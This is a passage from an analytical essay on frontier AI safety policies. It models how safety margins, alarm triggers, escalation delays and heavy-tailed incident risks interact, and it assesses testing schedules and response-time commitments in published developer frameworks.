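Raising the minimum from 5 to 8 costs 6 margin-years, compared with 10 for the full standing margin. It removes 75% of the extra incidents caused by delay with the heavy tail and 96% with the light tail. (Escalating five months early would add about 0.8 margin-years to the plan that starts at 8, and 2.1 to the plan that starts at 5.)

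Counting only the spending before the danger, the higher minimum is worthwhile under the heavy tail if an overwhelming incident costs more than about 3,200 margin-years. Adding a 10% chance that the alarm never sounds lowers this threshold to about 1,100. The case for a higher minimum therefore depends more on the risk of a missed alarm than on a three-month delay.

The developer should then repeat the calculation with more pessimistic assumptions. The first three rows below use the 1/x tail, and the last two use a tail index of 0.7, which is within the range the cyber and epidemic studies suggest.

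| Assumption | Trigger from 5 to 10 | Trigger from 8 to 10 | Standing margin of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-month window | 0.053 | 0.051 | 0.050 |
| One-year window | 0.060 | 0.053 | 0.050 |
| Alarm never sounds | 0.100 | 0.063 | 0.050 |
| Heavier tail, three-month window | 0.103 | 0.101 | 0.100 |
| Heavier tail, one-year window | 0.112 | 0.103 | 0.100 |

A longer delay increases the risk most under the plan with the lowest minimum, and the developer can counter this by raising the minimum or moving the alarm further from the danger. The heavier tail roughly doubles the risk under all three plans, including the standing margin, so a better alarm would barely help. To bring the risk back to 0.05 with a three-month window, the plan that starts at 8 would have to escalate to about 30 instead of 10. If safeguards that strong don't exist, the developer has to limit the damage that one incident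 can do.

### Signs of a poor design

A testing schedule can fail if tests are rarer than releases, which can be checked by comparing the date of every test with the date when staff or customers first used each model. Epoch AI lists seven Anthropic models released between 5 February and 24 July 2026, so all seven could fall between two tests six months apart. Anthropic reduces this problem by publishing a system card with each release as well as its periodic risk reports. A schedule can also fail if testing starts only when someone notices an improvement. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises Google's framework on this point, because by then the improvement may be too large to prepare for.

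A developer can run a drill to find out whether it has built the stronger safeguards before the alarm. It switches them on for a current model, times how long that takes, and sends known dangerous requests to see how many get through. If it has nothing to switch on, the escalation time in its alarm calculation is a guess.

A trigger that only losses can activate cannot prevent the first loss, so a developer can check what evidence would activate each trigger before anyone is harmed. It also helps to replay past data and see when the trigger would have activated. Anterola and colleagues do this for a proposed trigger that activates when AI progress runs at five times its earlier pace for at least three months. Claude Mythos Preview reached only 2.7 times the earlier pace, so the trigger would not have activated. They acknowledge that this trigger looks backward, so a developer would also need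 one that activates earlier.

**The policy states no response time.** A policy should say how many days may pass between the alarm and working safeguards, and what happens if the developer misses that deadline. A deadline for publishing an analysis, such as Anthropic's 30-day limit for analysing riskier internal models, is not enough because it sets no date for stronger protection. Anthropic's policy also provides for an outside review, about once a year, of whether the company followed its own procedures. In the worked example, capability rises 12 points in a year, which is more than the distance between the alarm and the danger, so a yearly review could come too late. A reviewer should therefore check the response time before the alarm sounds.
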